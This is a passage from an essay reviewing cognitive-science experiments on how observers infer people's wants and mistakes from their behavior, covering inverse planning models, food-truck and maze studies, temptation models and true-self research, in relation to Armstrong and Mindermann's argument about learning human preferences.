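The middle value is the most probable, but not by much, since an Ernie who didn't care would also take the crackers half the time. The children had better evidence, because the experimenter told them that Ernie "always" chose this way. If he made each choice five times, the probability of the middle value would rise to 0.88. How quickly an observer becomes confident also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a single pair of choices raises the probability of the middle value only from 0.33 to 0.35, because an observer who thinks Ernie is that erratic can't conclude much from what he does.

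Suppose that crackers are worth 5 to Ernie and cookies 4. On the short box their utilities are 4 and 3, and with the crackers on the tall box they are 2 and 3. Reversing every sign changes these to −4 and −3, then −2 and −3, and makes $\beta$ −2.5. This Ernie dislikes both foods, crackers more than cookies, enjoys climbing, and tends to take whatever has the lowest utility. He still takes the crackers in the first case and the cookies in the second, with the same probabilities, because the choice rule uses only the product $\beta U$, and $(-\beta)(-U) = \beta U$.

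Watching Ernie could never rule out this reading. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues rule it out by defining their model's noise parameter, $1/\beta$, as positive. A positive $\beta$ is therefore a normative assumption, and all the conclusions about crackers depend on it.

The children could have done without assuming the sign of $\beta$ if they had assumed instead that climbing the tall box is unpleasant for Ernie. A perverse Ernie who took the crackers from the short box must like them less than cookies. Moving the crackers to the tall box makes them a worse option still, so he should be even more likely to choose them. He switches to the cookies, which is evidence against perversity. But the assumption that climbing is unpleasant for Ernie is already about what he wants. The experimenter supplied it by making him pant, and the children had to take panting as a sign of discomfort, though some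 people climb for fun. An observer has to start with some assumption, such as the sign of $\beta$ or the sign of the cost.

The other experiments in the 2014 paper also gave the children half of the answer. In one, the experimenter said that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. When the cookies were on the tall box, both puppets took the crackers from the short one. Asked who couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children named Cookie Monster, since Grover had no reason to try. In a version with clovers and daisies, Grover was the one with a preference, and 13 of 16 named him. In another experiment, the children had to find out whether a puppet could climb, and 14 of 16 put its favorite snack on the tall box. These inferences are impressive for a six-year-old, but the children were told either what the puppet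 wanted or how hard the action was for it, and inferred the other. The theorem is about cases where the observer is told neither.

Even when an observer knows the sign of every reward and cost, a choice shows only how the rewards compare with the costs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Sally, who jumps over a wall to get a cookie. Her jump is consistent with her loving cookies and finding the jump hard, but also with her finding the jump easy and the cookie mediocre.

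How much a choice reveals also depends on the effort it takes. If Ernie spends 3 units of effort to get a snack, it must be worth more than 3 to him, while a snack that takes 1 unit could be worth anything above 1. Refusals reveal more when the effort required is low. If he turns down a snack that takes 1 unit, he hardly wants it, but he might turn down one that takes 3 and still want it a fair amount. This is why the toddlers in the earlier experiment held a refusal against the competent puppet and excused the clumsy one.

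### The food trucks

Ernie could see both snacks, but people often act without knowing what is available, so observers have to infer their beliefs as well as their wants. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to these cases with a model called Bayesian theory of mind.

A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns around and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this scene on a screen concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had walked around the building because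 he wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck there. They inferred his favorite even though that truck never appeared.

The model reaches the same conclusion by simulating students. Each simulated student has a utility for each truck and a set of probabilities for what is in the far spot. He loses a little utility with every step, notices whatever comes into his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans accordingly, with some noise. The model starts with a roughly even spread over possible utilities and beliefs, then gives more weight to the simulated students who would have walked as the real one did. Since a student who loved Korean food would have stopped at the first truck, and one who loved Lebanese food would not have turned back, most of the weight goes to students who were hoping for Mexican food.

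The researchers recruited 17 people from MIT's participant pool and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 16 rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. The researchers generated 78 scenarios and analyzed 73, leaving out five that did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. They then correlated the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of three weaker models. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rose and fell exactly in step.

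| Model | How it differs from the full model | Fit to ratings of desires | Fit to ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | No mental states, only weights attached to movements toward or away from each spot | 0.62 | 0.77 |

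The results for the first two rival models show that beliefs and the effort of walking both matter, and that leaving either out of the model also worsens its predictions of the other judgments. A model that ignores effort can barely predict what viewers think the student believed, because a long detour is evidence of a strong expectation only if the student would rather avoid detours.

The 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Viewers' ratings of desires differed between types but hardly at all within them, so the 0.91 for desires mainly shows that the model predicts very well how people judge desires in seven kinds of situation. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions for single scenarios and the ratings of desires fell to 0.07, which is indistinguishable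 from zero. For beliefs, where viewers did respond to the details of the layout, it was 0.28.

A second experiment, with 176 participants, reversed the task. The researchers told participants which of three food carts a person liked best, second best and least, showed them only the path he took, and asked them to work out where the carts were. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, against 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for MotionHeuristic and 0.46 for NoCost. The researchers had not designed the model for this task, so the result is better evidence for the model than another set of desire ratings would have been.

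### What the fit measures

These correlations measure how well the model predicts the viewers' judgments, not whether those judgments were accurate. The first experiment couldn't test accuracy because the student was a triangle on a grid, with no real preference among the trucks.

Baker and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that best fitted the viewers' ratings, which was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The fitted $\beta$ is an estimate of how erratic the viewers took the student to be, not of how erratic real students are, which the study did not measure. Viewers who expected more wandering would have produced a lower value.

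If everyone in a population inferred the opposite of what people want, a model with $\beta = -2.5$ and all utilities reversed would predict their ratings equally well, again with a fit of 0.91. That fit would again be evidence that they share a way of inferring wants from actions.

High correlations with average ratings don't show that individual observers agree. If half the viewers gave the Mexican truck 7 and the other half gave it 1, the average would be 4, and a model that predicted 4 would score well even though no viewer gave that rating.

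Jara-Ettinger and colleagues would not dispute these criticisms, since they offer their model only as an account of people's intuitive theory and rely on a default bias to choose between readings of an action's costs and rewards. They add that people's tastes overlap, since nearly everyone likes sweets and dislikes wasting time, and that knowing this helps observers find the appropriate reading. These are normative assumptions, which the psychologists state fairly briefly.

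In their concluding remarks, the same researchers go further, calling commonsense psychology "at its core, right" and saying that people understand each other more often than not. Their experiments don't test this. They also say the intuitive theory could go wrong when someone fails to do us a small favor. We may conclude that she doesn't care about us, when in fact she meant to help but planned badly.

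Baker and colleagues distinguish between domains. Walking toward food is an ancient activity, and people may do it efficiently, in which case observers who expect efficiency will be right about what walkers want. But observers may also expect efficiency in areas where people plan badly. The researchers suggest that this is why behavioral economists' experiments surprise readers, who had credited people with more rationality than they have. If so, the shared theory causes errors in just those cases where it is hardest to tell wants from mistakes.

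Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios, and Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) made a similar selection in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*. They began with 27 scenarios in which an agent made two trips, and removed ten because the agent violated the principle of rational action. Removing such scenarios is sensible when testing a theory of how people interpret rational agents. But in the missing scenarios a viewer would have had to decide whether the agent had an odd want or had made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument relies on that judgment.

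Maya's lie-ins would be hard for these models as well. A noisy chooser with fixed rewards must prefer whatever she does most often, so the model implies that staying in bed is better for her. It can still represent her as wanting to run. If the run is worth 10, staying in bed is worth 6, and getting up tired subtracts 5, then the run is the more attractive outcome, but its utility is only 5 and she does better to stay in bed. This is choosy Maya again, with her reluctance counted as a penalty for getting up. The model cannot express what most people say about her, that going back to sleep was the error, because the only mistakes it allows are false beliefs and random slips. Richer models, such as those of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, add poor planning and a bias toward the present.

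### Terrain, candy and errands

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues applied inverse planning to an experiment in which adults watched an agent cross a map with easy and difficult terrain, collecting packages or leaving them. The adults judged both how hard each terrain was for her and how much she valued each package. The naive utility calculus predicted the adults' answers better than models that only infer a goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020) extends the theory to scenes with several objects and several episodes of action by distinguishing desires, goals and intentions. According to the summary in the online directory Project Awesome, the theory's predictions of how people infer costs and rewards are quantitatively accurate.

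Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp study how people infer preferences from someone's choices rather than from where she walks, and they call their version of the idea inverse decision-making. *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (2011) introduced a task in which people see what someone chose and what she passed up. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), participants ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one item, X.

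Suppose the items are candies. Someone who takes X when she could have had A, B, C or D instead seems to like X, but someone who takes a bag containing X, A, B and C over a bag with only D may just want more candy. If every other candy has a utility of 1, X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, and $\beta$ is 1, then in the model the first choice raises the probability that X is worth 3 from 0.50 to 0.76. The second raises it only to 0.51, because almost anyone would take four candies over one. Participants' ranking was in line with the model's.

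The items could also be unpleasant, such as electric shocks. Somebody who accepts four different shocks to avoid a fifth must find the fifth one dreadful, so this choice reveals a great deal, although the equivalent choice with candy revealed almost nothing. Both choices are written with the same pattern of letters. The participants could tell them apart because they already knew that people like candy and dislike shocks, which they could not have learned from any list of choices without some premise about the sign of $\beta$.

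In another of these experiments, participants did not expect decision makers to maximize utility perfectly. This supports including noise in the model. Observers allow for some kind of mistake, although random mistakes are the easiest kind to allow for.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues considered wants with more structure, such as wanting coffee and milk in any order, or wanting tea first and then a scone. Their model combines a preference for simple wants with the assumption that agents are efficient, and its correlation with the judgments of 33 participants was 0.92. A second model, which kept only the preference for simplicity and accepted any want the agent's actions would satisfy, reached 0.80. Kokotajlo suggested that something like Occam's razor guides ordinary judgment, and simplicity does seem to account for much of what people say in this task, though adding an assumption about how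 agents choose improves the fit. But simplicity here means the simplicity of a want, written in a small language that the researchers designed, and the second model did not have to compare Maya with her mirror image.

### Plans or cues

Observers' judgments might match an inverse planning model's predictions even if the observers aren't doing anything like inverse planning. They could use cue-based rules such as "people want what they reach for" or "her goal is whatever she last moved toward". Philip Blythe, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller proposed an account of this kind in 1999, and Jeffrey Zacks proposed another in 2004. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman have suggested that learned associations between agents, objects and places explain some of infants' apparent understanding of false beliefs.

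The food-truck study provides mixed evidence for cue-based models. MotionHeuristic predicted viewers' judgments of beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), even though it contains no beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them, so it missed the differences between scenarios within each cluster. It was also the worst of the models at predicting judgments of desires. It needed ten weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second, whereas the full model needed only a change in $\beta$ for the second.

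Still, the people who built this heuristic were arguing for its rival, and a defender of cues might have chosen better ones. The heuristic would do better on the mazes with a rule about passing up gaps. Jern and colleagues object that such repairs have no end. Social psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s listed features that make a choice informative, such as the chosen option having something the others lack, but they never gave a complete list or a way to decide when two features point in different directions. An inverse model doesn't require a list, because the informative features follow from a few assumptions about how people choose. This is a good reason to prefer it as a theory, but weaker evidence about what goes on in people's heads, since a mind might well contain an untidy collection of rules.

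Whether observers rely on cues or on general assumptions about choice matters less for the argument from agreement than for the prospects of a machine that infers wants. "People want what they reach for" is also a normative assumption. It rules out the perverse readings as firmly as a positive $\beta$ does, and neither can be inferred from behavior alone. But a few general assumptions about choice would apply to situations that nobody had met before, while a machine that learned a long list of cues could fail as soon as the cues changed.

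### The cost of considering every want

The strongest argument for cues is that they are fast. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the computations in a theory of cognition must be "tractable in the real world in which people live" (quoted in Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017, *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*). Inverse planning in general does not meet this requirement. Mark Blokpoel and colleagues proved in 2013 that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

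Zeppi and Blokpoel illustrate this with an example in which the work doubles with each item added to the input and each step takes a hundredth of a millisecond. An input of 20 items then takes about ten seconds, and one of 50 takes more than 350 years. An input of 100 takes far longer than the age of the universe, whereas Maya's sister makes her inference in a moment.

Kwisthout and van Rooij point out in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* that many Bayesian computations remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examine five ways of understanding the claim that people only behave "as if" they did the calculation, and conclude that none of them avoids the intractability problem.

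Baker and colleagues accept that their full calculation, which is manageable with three food trucks and one hidden parking spot, could become intractable in more complex settings. They say their theory describes what observers compute and leaves open how they compute it. Observers might alternate between estimating what the student wants and using that estimate to work out what he believed. A neural network might also learn to produce quick approximate answers.

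Blokpoel and colleagues worked out which limits would also make it manageable to infer goals in real life. It is enough if a person pursues few goals at once and each goal can take few forms. Someone with ten goals, each of which could take five forms, presents an observer with nearly ten million combinations, but someone with three such goals presents only 125. It is also enough if each goal can take few forms and one explanation stands out clearly from the rest. Limiting the number of actions observed, or the range of actions the person can choose from, is not enough.

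The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki thinks societies create limits like these through what he calls mindshaping. People imitate each other, teach their children, enforce norms and try to live up to the stories they tell about themselves, which makes them more alike and easier to interpret. Mindshaping would blur the contrast between identification and convention, because a shared way of interpreting people could help make them fit that interpretation. In a town where everyone treats lying in as a lapse, children learn to describe Maya as weak-willed, but some may also grow up wanting to run at six.

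Zeppi and Blokpoel found a gap in this explanation. Every known way of making inverse planning tractable requires that each goal can take only a few forms, and none of the mechanisms Zawidzki describes would ensure that. Neighbors could share all their possible goals and still have far too many to search through. When Maya switches off her alarm, her sister thinks of running and sleeping but not Portuguese. Zeppi and Blokpoel could only suggest that what narrows the options is either an undiscovered form of mindshaping or a separate ability to pick out what is relevant.

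## Experiments on telling mistakes from wants

Maya's sister picks out running and sleeping from all the things Maya might want, and she also says which of the two is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gets most of its force from agreement about mistakes. Experimenters have studied judgments about mistakes ranging from a bad choice of fruit to a slide into alcoholism, and people seem to agree about some of these much more than others.

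### A puppet that says "yuck"

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment with four-year-olds and two puppets. Both puppets reached for a rambutan rather than an African cucumber, but one then said "yuck". When the experimenter asked which puppet had never seen the fruits before, the children picked the one that had said "yuck". They also succeeded in a version where the puppet changed its mind instead of saying "yuck". When they knew which puppet was new to the fruits, they could guess which one had said "yuck".

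The children treated one of two identical choices as an error and put it down to ignorance. If they had taken choices at face value, they would have said that both puppets liked rambutans. To judge as they did, they had to assume that "yuck" expresses dislike and that puppets try to choose food they will enjoy. These assumptions are normative, though hardly controversial. The puppet also made the judgment easy by rejecting its choice straight away.

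### Wasted keys and misspelled words

The food-truck model could already handle errors that come from ignorance. But people also lock themselves out of houses whose locks they know perfectly well. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended inverse planning to agents whose goals, plans and actions can all go wrong:

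- **Goals.** At each step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who means to spell "fiery" has "firey" in mind. It may later switch back.
- **Plans.** The agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out this partial plan, and then plans again. It can therefore walk into a dead end that a longer look would have revealed.
- **Actions.** With a small probability, the agent does something other than what it planned, such as dropping a block.

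The planning is also imperfect within its limits. When the agent looks ahead toward a goal $g$, it explores a situation $s$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

where $f(s,g)$ is the estimated total cost of reaching the goal by way of $s$, and a higher $\gamma$ makes the search more haphazard. The model observer knows that agents work like this and uses Bayes' rule to infer the original goal. For comparison, the researchers used the noisy but far-sighted planner of the earlier models, which works out the value of every situation in advance and makes only random slips.

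In the first experiment, people watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three colored gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The 16 animations included efficient routes, false steps, routes that doubled back for a key, and mistakes that put the gem out of reach. In one of these mistakes, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second door. Viewers recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, though they could see that it would never get there. At that moment, the far-sighted model assigned a lower probability to the red gem being the goal and a higher probability to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

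Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an observer considers only red and yellow and at first thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that a far-sighted agent wastes the key 2% of the time if it wants the red gem, since this ruins its chances, and 4% of the time if it wants the yellow one, since it then loses only a little time. Seeing the agent waste the key lowers the probability of red from 0.50 to 0.33. Now suppose that an agent who wants the red gem has a one in four chance of looking no further than the first door, and that it always wastes the key on that door when this happens. It will waste the key with probability $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.265$, and the probability of red rises to $0.265/(0.265+0.04)$, or about 0.87. The mistake is now evidence that the agent wants the red gem, because short-sightedness leads to this mistake only in an agent who wants that gem.

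In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", viewers concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The far-sighted model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which would have taken fewer moves to reach from that stack.

The full model's correlation with average human judgments was 0.87 in the maze task (18 participants) and 0.86 in the block task (27 participants). Overall, it fitted better than the far-sighted model and the versions that left out one kind of mistake. But simpler models did slightly better when the agent only slipped, and the far-sighted model did surprisingly well on bad plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this was because the agent could undo those plans in a move or two, so they looked like slips.

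The researchers gave each agent a goal and paid participants according to how much probability they put on it, so answers could be right or wrong. Participants mostly did well. But the researchers excluded two of the 20 participants in the maze task and five of the 32 in the block task, either for failing comprehension questions or for scoring too few points. Someone who consistently interpreted the agents in an unusual way could have been excluded for a low score, so the results may make people look more alike than they are.

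The experiments also mainly measured judgments about goals. For mistakes, the researchers asked participants after each of their last two animations whether the agent had made one. Nobody reported a mistake when the agent hadn't made one. When it had, 81% noticed in the maze task and 70% in the block task, but participants correctly identified mistakes in action only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognizing the mistake. This is useful in everyday life, but it means that two observers who agree that the agent wanted "pear" may disagree about what went wrong.

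Even a perfect observer would sometimes be unsure which mistake someone had made. A person who turns back for her keys one step out of the house may simply have moved too soon, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she more likely forgot to plan. The researchers chose animations that made one explanation more likely than another. They also told participants what the agent might want, so participants didn't have to consider other goals, such as standing in front of a locked door.

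### Alice, Beth and the donut store

Maya's mistake, if it is one, differs from these because she knows what time it is and her hand does what she intends when she reaches for the alarm. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model for people like her.

In the main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there instead. This is odd whichever place she prefers. If she preferred the cafe, we would expect her to continue to it, and if she wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to another branch of the same store closer to where she started. Beth, who has similar tastes, goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store.

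The model explains both walks by hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the value drops most steeply at short delays. At a delay of $d$, a reward has its full value multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Someone like this may take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the \$100.

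Weak-willed Maya fits this pattern. Suppose staying in bed gives her a reward of 6 at once, running gives her a reward of 10 an hour later, and $k$ is 1 per hour both on a tired morning and on the evening before it. At ten in the evening, eight hours before the alarm, staying in bed is worth $6/9$, or about 0.67, and running is worth $10/10$, or 1, so she sets the alarm. At six in the morning, staying in bed is worth 6 and running is worth $10/2$, or 5, so she switches the alarm off.

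Evans and colleagues distinguish between "naive" agents, who don't foresee such a change of mind, and "sophisticated" agents, who do. Alice is naive, while Beth is sophisticated and takes the long way round because she knows what she would do at the door of the donut store. Maya would be naive if she went to bed believing that she would run, and sophisticated if she put her alarm clock across the room.

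The model includes agents with different tastes, beliefs, degrees of impatience and amounts of random noise. Some are naive, some are sophisticated and some don't discount at all. The model infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donuts.

The model relies on the normative assumption that Alice's preferences are the undiscounted values. This gives priority to what she wants when she sets out over what she wants when she smells the donuts. Most people would probably do the same, but her walk doesn't require that choice. One could also say that Alice knows best what she wants when she is at the door, and that her plan was mistaken.

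Three experiments compared the model with people. In the first, 120 people saw the agent go straight to the cafe twice and knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. They then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting variety. But the earlier trips had already indicated that the agent preferred the cafe, so participants only had to explain the lapse.

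In the second experiment, participants weren't shown the agent's earlier trips or told that the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's in which a noodle shop on her route was closed. Temptation now ranked below simpler explanations, such as that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut store or liked the other branch better, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model also ranked temptation below such explanations, because temptation explains the behavior only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. For example, with $k$ at 1 and staying in bed worth 6, Maya will set her alarm and then ignore it only if running is worth between about 6.7 and 12 to her. If it is worth less, she won't set the alarm, and if it is worth more, she will get up.

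The third experiment is the closest to Maya's case. Fifty people saw the same agent choose the donut store twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe, and then judged which place it preferred. Counting the choices would suggest the donut store, as would a model without temptation. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants chose the cafe.

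The model predicted an almost even split and people's answers matched it, which Evans and colleagues count as agreement between the model and people. The split does suggest that many people were not just counting, but it is poor evidence that people agree with each other. If 54% choose one answer and 46% the other, two participants picked at random will give the same answer with probability $0.54^2 + 0.46^2$, or about 0.50, the same as if they had all tossed coins.

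The researchers also tested how well the model infers preferences by comparing its inferences with people's answers, assuming that people are experts in simple and familiar situations. They list finding an alternative standard as a priority for later work.

### Which self is the true one

To explain Alice's behavior by temptation, an observer has to decide which of two competing desires better represents her. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied similar decisions by asking people about the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. They found that observers tend to see someone's true self in behavior that the observers themselves consider good.

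The original experiments were fairly small, with 130 and 201 participants. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both with 803 Americans and a preregistered design. Participants read about people who differed from them in almost every way and who had changed their behavior. In the first experiment, four changes were for the better, four for the worse, and four neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither.

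On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment but still large. A common measure of such effects is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to other factors. The moral quality of the change accounted for 20% in the replication and 39% in the original. When participants rated on a nine-point scale how true people were being to themselves after the change, it accounted for 22% in the replication and 33% in the original.

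The results for alcoholism are especially relevant to judgments about weakness of will. Among participants who read about someone who changed for the better, about 65% said the change came from the true self. Among those who read about someone who changed for the worse, about 35% did. So most people saw sobriety as reflecting the true self, but about a third didn't. But when a boss changed, participants were more likely to see the true self in the bad change (59%) than in the good one (44%), though their ratings on the nine-point scale still favored the good change.

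The second experiment tested whether people of different politics would see different true selves. Four of the changes were in a conservative direction: from homosexual to heterosexual, from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious, and from promiscuous to monogamous. The other four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how far something deep within the person had always been calling for the change. These were the average ratings:

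| | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes that fit their own values. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment, with a partial eta squared of 0.35 instead of 0.04. One likely reason is that Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else, which left clearer groups to compare. The original experiment had made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative".

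People disagreed mostly about the conservative changes. Those who called themselves extremely conservative rated these 7.03 on average, and those who called themselves extremely liberal rated them 4.34. The same two groups differed by only 0.68 on the liberal changes. If ratings within each group roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the extremely conservative group would rate the conservative changes higher than a randomly chosen person from the extremely liberal group about four times out of five.

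These experiments asked about the true self, and people can really want things that aren't part of it. But *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) connects the experiments to judgments about wants and errors. Earlier studies had found that people's judgments about what someone values, and whether someone has shown weakness of will, seem to depend on whether they themselves find the behavior morally good. Five new experiments with the same materials traced this dependence to beliefs about the true self.

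This may affect how people judge Maya. Suppose she set her alarm for six to paint insults on a neighbor's wall, and slept in on four mornings out of five. Her pattern of behavior would be the same as before, but probably fewer people would say that she really wants to insult her neighbor and is too weak to get up. Some might say that her better nature keeps her in bed.

In Armstrong's proposal, an observer's empathy module $E$ takes only Maya's history $h_K$ as input. The true-self experiments suggest that it also takes the observer's own values $v$. If so, the sister's answer is $E(h_K, v_H)$ and the flatmate's is $E(h_K, v_J)$, and these can differ a lot even if the two have identical modules and have watched the same behavior. They might both assume that people deep down want what is good, but disagree about Maya because they disagree about what is good. A machine that learned this assumption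 from them would still need a way to choose whose values to use as $v$.

The political results have other possible explanations. Conservatives and liberals may hold different factual beliefs, for example about how often converts felt drawn to religion before they converted. Lee and Feldman also found that people attributed changes to the true self slightly more often when they thought the changes fitted social norms, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 in the political experiment. Participants also read short descriptions of strangers. Someone who had lived with the person described might have had better evidence and relied less on her own values.

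### Choosers who stand by their mistakes

Observers can also disagree about what counts as rational, even if they agree about what someone values. The best-known example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides what you win:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
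| First choice, option B | Nothing | \$5 million | \$1 million |
| Second choice, option C | \$1 million | \$1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, option D | Nothing | \$5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that this is a mistake. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose A or B, and the same whether you choose C or D, so they shouldn't affect either decision. Without them the two choices are identical, and anyone who takes A should take C. Allais replied that it can be reasonable to care about certainty, since only someone who picks B can end up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million.

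Savage made the choices that Allais expected, and later decided that he had been wrong. Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. They showed people an argument against the choices they had made and let them choose again, and many continued to violate Savage's principle. The study had only 29 participants and used no real money, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments have found the same persistence.

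Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, had them make choices between gambles where their choices could break those rules, and let them revise anything that conflicted. Participants adopted standard rules of rational choice 85% of the time and deliberately contrary rules only 10% of the time. Many then revised their choices to fit the standard rules, which suggests they saw the original choices as mistakes.

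Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the contrary rules had made the standard ones look more attractive than they were. They dropped the contrary rules, used gambles where fear of regret gives people a reason to break the standard ones, and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had never adopted the rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if people changed their choices to obey the rule and endorsed it at the end, and as intentional if they kept their choices and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations that the researchers could classify were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of these intentionally broke at least one rule.

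Whether people treat a violation as a mistake also depends on the rule. Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six. One was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other was that adding an option shouldn't change someone's preference between the options already there. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for independence, the rule involved in Allais's choices. They suggest that people may not notice when they break a complicated rule, so some of those who stood by their choices may not have understood the objection. But Herweg and colleagues found that even violations of transitivity were more often intentional than mistaken.

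In these experiments, the choosers themselves decided whether they had made an error. Many of them would still reject a rule that counts every Allais choice as an error after hearing the argument against their choices, even though the rule is clear and economists who used the same textbook could all agree on it.

People can also reject a charge of error because they can't see the error. Psychologists call the tendency to notice biases more readily in other people than in oneself the "bias blind spot". If Maya always sides with her own team over a disputed foul, her sister and flatmate may both call her biased while she insists that she just saw what happened. Observers could therefore agree on an error that the person making it denies. If everyone shared a bias, observers might not notice it, and would then agree that nothing had gone wrong and count its effects among the things that people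 want.

### Where agreement runs out

In slips, false beliefs and failed plans, the agent's goal stays the same, which helps observers agree. They can ask what she would have done with a steadier hand, better information or more planning. The puppet would have left the rambutan alone if it had known the taste, and the agent in the maze would have collected more keys if it had planned further ahead. Often the agent also corrects the error in front of the observer, by doubling back or saying "yuck".

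That question doesn't settle cases of weak will. Maya knows everything relevant about running and sleep, and still wants both. Someone has to decide which want counts for more, and their own values seem to affect the decision. The same is true of addiction, and even more so of religious and political conduct, where one observer may see a lapse and another a return to the true self. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is therefore strongest for errors that hardly anyone would mistake for wants, and weaker for regular failings such as Maya's lie-ins, which are the hardest for a machine to tell from wants.

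This contrast rests on very different kinds of experiments. The evidence about slips and failed plans comes from animated agents whose goals the researchers had assigned, while the evidence about addiction and politics comes from short stories and a question about selves. None of these experiments directly compared how much individual observers agree about wants with how much they agree about errors. The maze and block experiments compared a model with people's average judgments of goals, and participants were asked about mistakes only at the end. In the restaurant experiments, some people explained a walk and others named a preference.

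A direct test would show the same observers cases such as a dropped block, a forgotten key, a skipped run and a broken religious fast, and ask what each person wanted and where, if anywhere, she went wrong. Researchers could then calculate consensus separately for wants and for errors, much as Kenny does for personality traits. They would need observers with different values, because a group who all admired early rising might agree about Maya's lie-ins as readily as about a dropped block.

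## Where the shared assumptions come from

Armstrong and Mindermann say that the priors people share are "not learned from observations". That would be true if people were born with them. But a child could also get them from her own experience of wanting things, or from adults who already talk about wants and mistakes. In either case, she would not be inferring wants from behavior alone.

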